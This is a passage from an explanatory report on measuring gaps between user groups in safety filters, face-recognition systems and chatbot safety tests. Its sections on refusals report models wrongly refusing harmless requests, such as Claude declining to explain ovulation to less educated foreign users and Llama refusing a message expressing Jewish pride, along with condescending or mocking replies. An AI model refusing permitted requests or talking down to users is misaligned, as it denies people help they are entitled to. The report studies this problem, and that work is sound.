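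Comparing the best and worst of many languages also exaggerates differences. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and each language was tested on 100 texts, the highest and lowest measured rates would differ by about 9 percentage points on average. The share of harmless texts that the larger Qwen3Guard flagged differed by 11 points between its best and worst languages, no more than chance would produce in this test. The share of hateful texts it missed differed by 69 points, far more than the 24 expected by chance.

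These error rates don't apply to ordinary messages, because the harmless texts were deliberately difficult. The guard models are also meant for screening chatbot requests, not moderating hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues all have ties to a company that sells a different kind of detector, although they did not test its product.

### Face matching

Face-matching systems score how similar two photos are and report a match when the score is above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly matches. This rate doesn't depend on how common true matches are, so the base rate can't explain a gap between groups.

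Precision depends on the base rate. According to the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5%. If wanted people had been a tenth as common among passers-by, precision would have been about 95% with the same system and false positive rate.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms from many developers. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes gaps in false matches to similarity scores that are shifted for some groups, possibly because the training data included too few of their faces. The gaps vary greatly between algorithms. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives results for searches of a large photo database for people who are not in it. With one algorithm, false positives were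 about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for European women, while with another, no group's rate was more than three times that of European women.

The database contributed to these gaps because it had 3.4 times as many East Asian women as European women, and more faces mean more chances of a false match. If a search works like many separate comparisons, this accounts for a factor of about 3.4. For the first algorithm, that leaves a factor of roughly 60 to explain.

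A British test removed this complication by using a database of about 180,000 photos with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the algorithm that police use to search the Police National Database, with photos of 401 volunteers. Without a threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With a threshold, large differences appeared:

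| Group | Wrong match, person not in the database (threshold 0.8) | Correct match, person in the database (threshold 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.1% | 92% |
| White men | 0.0% | 91% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 97% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83% |

Asian people had more false matches and more correct ones, as one would expect if their scores were shifted upwards. Black women had far more false matches than White women but no more correct ones, so their scores separated the two less clearly. A higher threshold for Black women would reduce false matches but miss more correct ones. No group had any false matches at a threshold of 0.9, so a strict threshold can hide a gap that reappears when police lower it.

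Who police search for also affects who is wrongly matched. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the results at a threshold of 0.7 if searches had the same demographic make-up as arrests. White men would make up 69% of the searches but 29% of the top false matches, while Black women would make up 1% of the searches and 9% of the top false matches. That 9% is much lower than the 37% in a test with equal numbers from each group, but still about nine times Black women's share of the searches.

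## Language-model safety tests that compare users

Researchers usually test a chatbot's safety by sending it a set of questions and having people or another language model mark each answer as acceptable or not. They report a rate, such as the share of harmful requests the chatbot helped with, the share of harmless ones it refused, or the share of questions it got wrong. These tests rarely involve a score that ranks requests, so there is usually no AUC that a narrow risk spread could lower. A group's requests can still affect these rates, and we need to know how before asking how much of a gap comes from the groups themselves.

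A group's failure rate is an average over its requests. If a share s₁ of the requests are of one type and the chatbot fails on a share f₁ of those, and so on for the other types, then

failure rate = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …

Two groups can have different rates because they send different requests (the s terms) or because the chatbot responds differently to the same kind of request (the f terms). The first cause is the closest counterpart to a difference in base rates. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, whoever sends them. If 30% of one group's requests and 10% of another's are harmful, it will refuse 30.5% of the first group's requests and 13.5% of the second's. Reporting refusal rates separately for harmful and harmless requests removes this gap.

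Like a pooled AUC, an overall pass rate can hide a badly served group. The pass rate is simpler because it involves no cross-group pairs, so each group counts in proportion to its share of the test. If a chatbot passes 99.5% of the time for most users and 90% of the time for a group that makes up 5% of them, its overall pass rate is 99%. That group has 20 times the failure rate of everyone else and accounts for about half of all failures. A representative test of 1,000 questions would include only 50 from the group, with about five failures, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 3% to 22%. To measure a small group's failure rate more precisely, testers therefore need to include more of its questions than its share of users would suggest.

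### Paired and unpaired tests

In a paired test, researchers ask the same questions for every user and change only what the chatbot knows about the user. The questions can't be harder or more harmful for one group, so a difference in base rates can't explain a gap. In an unpaired test, each group has its own questions, as in a sample of real conversations or a separate question set for each language. A gap can then come from the questions, the chatbot or both. (A translated question set is roughly paired, provided the translation keeps each question's meaning and seriousness.)

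Pairing also makes small gaps easier to detect. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly for one user and 87% for another. If the two users ask separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 percentage points. If they ask the same questions, only the questions with different results affect the gap. If the chatbot answers 60 questions correctly for only the first user and 30 for only the second, the standard error is √(60 + 30 − 30²/1,000)/1,000, or about 0.9 points.

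Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, show how to correct an unpaired test for one kind of difference. They tested 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on prompts mentioning various groups. As in the studies of comment filters, the groups are the people mentioned, not the people writing. Some groups appeared more often in toxic prompts, which models refuse more often. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore recalculated each group's refusal rate as if its prompts had the same toxic share as the whole benchmark:

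adjusted rate = (refusal rate on the group's harmless prompts × overall harmless share) + (refusal rate on its toxic prompts × overall toxic share).

The adjustment changed a group's refusal rate by at most 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 points for Teuken, a European model. Other differences were much larger. For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the same benchmark. The share of toxic prompts can't explain that gap, because none of these prompts were toxic.

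The harmless prompts about one group may still be more ambiguous than those about another, and an adjustment with only two categories can't correct for this. But ambiguity doesn't explain some refusals, such as when Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message whose writer only expressed pride in being Jewish. A paired test, which changes only the group's name in otherwise identical prompts, would show whether the group itself affects the response.

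A model that refuses more often doesn't necessarily give fewer harmful answers. Across the 21 models, the rate of wrongful refusals was almost uncorrelated with the rate of harmful answers (−0.03). An Indian model, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless prompts in one benchmark and still gave harmful answers to 12% of toxic ones. A comparison between groups therefore needs both rates.

Question sets written for one group raise the same difficulty. *GrandGuard* (2026) sorts the risks that chatbots pose to older people into 50 types, and other researchers have written similar tests for children. Such tests can reveal dangers that a general test misses. But if a chatbot fails many of the questions, it may be treating older people badly, or the questions may be hard no matter who asks them. Repeating the questions with a younger user's details would help distinguish these explanations.

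### Users with less education or weaker English

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography of an invented user before each question, then compared the answers. The questions came from SciQ (1,000 science exam questions) and TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite common misconceptions). The models were GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, which newer models have since replaced.

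In the best-controlled of their experiments, the two biographies in each pair differed in education but had the same hobbies and very similar wording. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
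| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Claude, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude's science accuracy was 25 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than for the more educated one, on the same questions. The gap between the two American users was only about two points. Differences in base rates or question difficulty could not have caused the 25-point gap.

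Poole-Dayan and colleagues base most of their conclusions on comparing a model's answers with and without a user biography. For Llama 3, every biography lowered science accuracy, by 12 to 23 points, and accuracy was almost as low with the educated American's biography as with the less educated Iranian's. Much of the drop seems to come from having extra text before the question, so comparing one biography with another is a better test of how the model treats different users.

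The wording of the biographies also matters. In the main experiments, the educated native speaker was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist, while the less educated one was a Texan called Jimmy who wrote in heavy dialect about his love of fishing and fixing cars. In those experiments, GPT-4 was significantly less accurate on the misconception questions for less educated users, but it showed no significant differences with the matched biographies. It may have been reacting more to dialect or caricature than to education. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies may exaggerate the results.

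Claude's refusals followed a similar pattern to its errors. It refused 3.6% of questions without a biography, 3.0% for less educated Americans, 3.8% for highly educated foreign users and 10.9% for less educated foreign users. The rate rose substantially only when users were both less educated and foreign. For example, Claude declined to tell one such user when ovulation usually occurs, although it answered the other users correctly. The researchers read the refusals and judged about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users condescending or mocking.

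Few people give a chatbot their biography before asking a science question, but chatbots can now remember details from earlier conversations, so they may have similar information anyway.

### Names in ChatGPT

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ran a much larger paired test. They took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. They compared names associated with women and men, and with Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people. The method resembles a 2004 experiment in which fictitious job applications with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

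A language model, GPT-4o, compared the responses without being shown which name went with which response. Its comparisons showed no statistically significant differences in quality, such as accuracy or clarity, by gender or race. GPT-4o was also used to rate whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype.

Chance alone can produce pairs of responses that look stereotyped. Suppose ChatGPT suggests an engineering project half the time and a teaching project half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the man will get engineering and the woman teaching, and in another quarter the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this example.

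For random English requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. But many requests, such as a question about a ratio, give a model little opportunity to stereotype. When asked to write a story, the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a rate above 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on all 66 kinds of task the researchers examined. An average over all requests can therefore make a bias look negligible even if it is noticeable in the few tasks where it can occur.

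The results for race are less certain, because GPT-4o's ratings matched people's less closely. Their correlation with the average human rating was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. A low rate of racial stereotypes could partly reflect this difference between GPT-4o's ratings and people's.

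Replaying the same message with a new name shows whether the name matters, but not whether ChatGPT responds worse to topics or writing styles that are more common in one group, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. A name is also a weak signal, and at the time ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of a user's chats. The small effect of names is therefore compatible with the large effect that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found for some biographies, which gave the chatbot much more information about the user.

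Measuring what users experience would require both real conversations and replays of them with different user details. The real conversations would show the total gap between groups, and the replays would estimate how much of that gap comes from the information the chatbot has about the user.

### The same answer for a more vulnerable user

Giving everyone the same advice can also be unsafe. Advice to cut spending by skipping a meal might be harmless to most people and dangerous to someone with diabetes. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this with health and financial advice that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in response to questions containing no personal details. A language model rated the safety of each answer twice on a scale from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular user described in a profile. People with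 professional experience in health care or finance wrote the profiles.

For highly vulnerable users, such as people with several health or money problems at once, the average rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly. The chatbots had no information about who was asking, so they can't have discriminated. The same advice was riskier for some users because of their circumstances. This resembles a difference in base rates, since the chance of harm differs between groups before the chatbot answers.

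A second experiment tested whether users could solve the problem by saying more about themselves. Adding up to five personal facts to the question raised the rating for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, but left a gap of about one point between the ratings with and without the full profile. It made no significant difference whether the researchers added the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they were most likely to mention. The two lists were so similar that this is not very surprising. For health questions, 4.5 of the top five facts matched on average.

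The size of these effects is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's ratings against experts'. A language model might lower its rating whenever a profile describes hardship, even if the hardship has nothing to do with the advice. Adding irrelevant hardships to some profiles would be a simple way to test this. Kempermann and colleagues also used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability in each topic.

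If users' circumstances change what is safe, a chatbot should sometimes treat users differently. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tests whether chatbots do so. It defines a "user-specific unsafe response" as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group, and a chatbot passes by refusing to give it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, by contrast, count extra refusals for some users as a failure. Both approaches can be right, because a medical condition may well affect which diet is safe for a user, while a user's education has no bearing on whether it is safe to explain ovulation. A difference in refusal rates is therefore not enough to establish unfairness, and someone also has to judge whether the user's details were relevant to the request.

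Safety tests can also account for how often each kind of request occurs. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) does this for American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. It multiplies the estimated number of these teenagers (5.4 million) by how often they are assumed to ask, each chatbot's reach and how common each kind of problem is, then combines the result with failure rates and severity. The calculation deliberately includes base rates. If a chatbot fails on 5% of questions about a problem that makes up 2% of conversations, and on 0.5% of questions about one that makes up 40%, the second problem produces twice as many failures. The failure rates are uncertain, however, because the language model that labelled the responses agreed exactly with experts on 77% of a sample of 30, so the true rate of agreement could be anywhere between about 58% and 90%.

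### Raters who disagree about safety

Every rate so far depends on someone's judgement of which answers are safe, and people from different groups may judge differently. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic groups rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke unsafe answers from a chatbot. After removing 19 careless raters, the researchers had 104 ratings of each conversation, compared with the usual three to five. Because all the raters judged the same conversations, a difference between groups of raters can't come from the conversations.

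The raters' majority view differed from a safety expert's label in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the expert judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. So a chatbot's failure rate on these conversations would be 26 percentage points higher with the expert labels than with the majority view. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between users in this section.

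A majority vote can also hide a whole group's view. Of the 104 raters in the dataset's final pool, 23 were Black. If all 23 considered a conversation unsafe and 28 of the other 81 raters agreed, the conversation would still count as safe by 53 votes to 51. If this happened often with conversations about race, a chatbot could have a low failure rate and still produce many answers that most Black users find unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues publish the individual ratings so that others can count the votes in different ways.

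*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed ratings from about 250 people in the United States and India, using a statistical model that allows for differences between individual raters and between conversations. Neither race nor gender alone was clearly related to safety ratings for most groups, but the combination of the two was. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. The sample included only 46 South Asian raters and 24 other Asian raters, counting both men and women, so a few unusual people could have influenced these results.

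Unpaired comparisons between users are harder to interpret when raters disagree. One group's conversations may involve topics on which raters disagree more, and that group's failure rate will then depend more on the choice of raters than other groups' rates do. A paired test is more reliable if the same raters judge both answers without knowing which user each was for, although they can still miss a gap if they all overlook the same failures.

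### Item difficulty as a counterpart of risk spread

Even in a paired test, the size of the gap between groups of users depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose each answer has a margin of safety, these margins follow a bell curve, and the chatbot fails when the margin is below zero. Suppose also that every margin is 0.3 standard deviations lower for one group.

| Questions | Failure rate, most users | Failure rate, disadvantaged group | Gap | Ratio |
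|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.16 points | 2.6 |
| Hard | 30% | 41% | 11 points | 1.4 |

The disadvantage is the same in both rows, but the gap is about 70 times as large on the hard questions. A tester using separate answers for each group would need about 300 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap on hard questions, and more than 10,000 on easy ones. A test made up of easy questions can therefore miss a disadvantage that causes a large gap on hard ones. The ratio between the two groups' results is larger on the easy questions, so a tester who divides the results instead of subtracting them will find that the gap looks worse on those questions.

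In these tests, the same disadvantage gives a larger gap on harder questions, so the gap depends on the questions as well as on how well the system works. Risk spread affects an AUC in a similar way. In Austin and Steyerberg's formula, a predictor with the same effect gives a higher AUC in a more varied group.

The parallel with risk spread is limited, though, because difficulty can't create a gap in a paired test. If the chatbot treats both users alike, their expected failure rates are the same as each other's, whether the questions are easy or hard, so difficulty can only make an existing gap larger or smaller. A narrow risk spread can create an AUC gap even if the score is exactly right for everyone. Risk spread is also a feature of the group, while the tester chooses the questions. And a failure rate depends mostly on how close the questions are to the point where the chatbot starts to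 fail, while an AUC depends on how widely people's risks vary. In this respect difficulty is more like infra-marginality, in which error rates depend on how many people are near a threshold.

In an unpaired test, a difference in question difficulty can create a gap by itself, much as a difference in base rates can. If hard questions make up 10% of one group's requests and 5% of another's, a chatbot with the failure rates in the table's second column will fail 3.1% of the time for the first group and 1.6% for the second, even though neither group is at a disadvantage on equally hard questions.

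Real gaps don't always grow with difficulty the way the example suggests. Poole-Dayan and colleagues divided the misconception questions into those designed to exploit models' weaknesses and the rest. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did significantly worse for less educated users than with no biography, but only on the first kind, which fits the example. But for the two Iranian users, Claude's gap was larger on the science questions (25 points), which were easier for it, than on the misconception questions (11 points). On the bell curve, the disadvantage was about 1.1 standard deviations on science and 0.3 on misconceptions, a pattern that a uniform disadvantage can't produce. Claude's refusals are a more likely explanation, since it tended to refuse less educated foreign users on particular topics that appear in science exams, such as anatomy and nuclear power.

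### Results by user group in system cards

AI companies publish a system card or model card with each major model that describes how they tested it. The safety results in recent cards mostly compare the new model with an older one rather than comparing groups of users.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) goes furthest in reporting results for one group, users under 18. Its section on model safety gives their results separately in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. No other user group has its own results in that section. The results don't show whether teenagers are safer or less safe than adults, because they measure how well each model follows stricter rules that apply only to teenagers. In a paired test, researchers could send the same requests from adult and teenage accounts and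 have judges check whether each response was suitable for that user.

OpenAI warns that these tests use difficult cases, many of them from real conversations, and that the failure rates don't represent ordinary use. Difficult cases make a disadvantage easier to detect, as the bell-curve example shows, but the gap in percentage points would be much larger than in everyday conversations. Selecting cases can also leave a group out. OpenAI built its general safety benchmark around conversations that earlier models handled badly. If the cases are representative of those failures, a small group will contribute few of them unless the models failed it much more often than other groups, and problems that nobody noticed won't appear at all.

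Anthropic's summaries of its 2026 safety tests are organised by topic rather than by user group. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performed similarly to the previous model on usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity. It reports that Claude Fable 5 had some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it says it largely fixed by changing the chatbot's standing instructions. These findings are useful, but even if the average result for conversations about self-harm is good, responses could still be worse for people who write in dialect or a second language.

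Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives its automated safety results only as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro, such as 0.10% for text, with a single figure for safety across several languages. Without the original failure rate, readers can't tell whether such a change is large or small. An average can also hide a large drop in one language. With ten equally weighted languages, a safety score could fall by 5 points in one and rise by about 0.7 in each of the others, and the average would still improve by 0.1. Publishing the failure rate and the number of test questions for each language would let readers judge the size of a change and see drops like this, without new tests.
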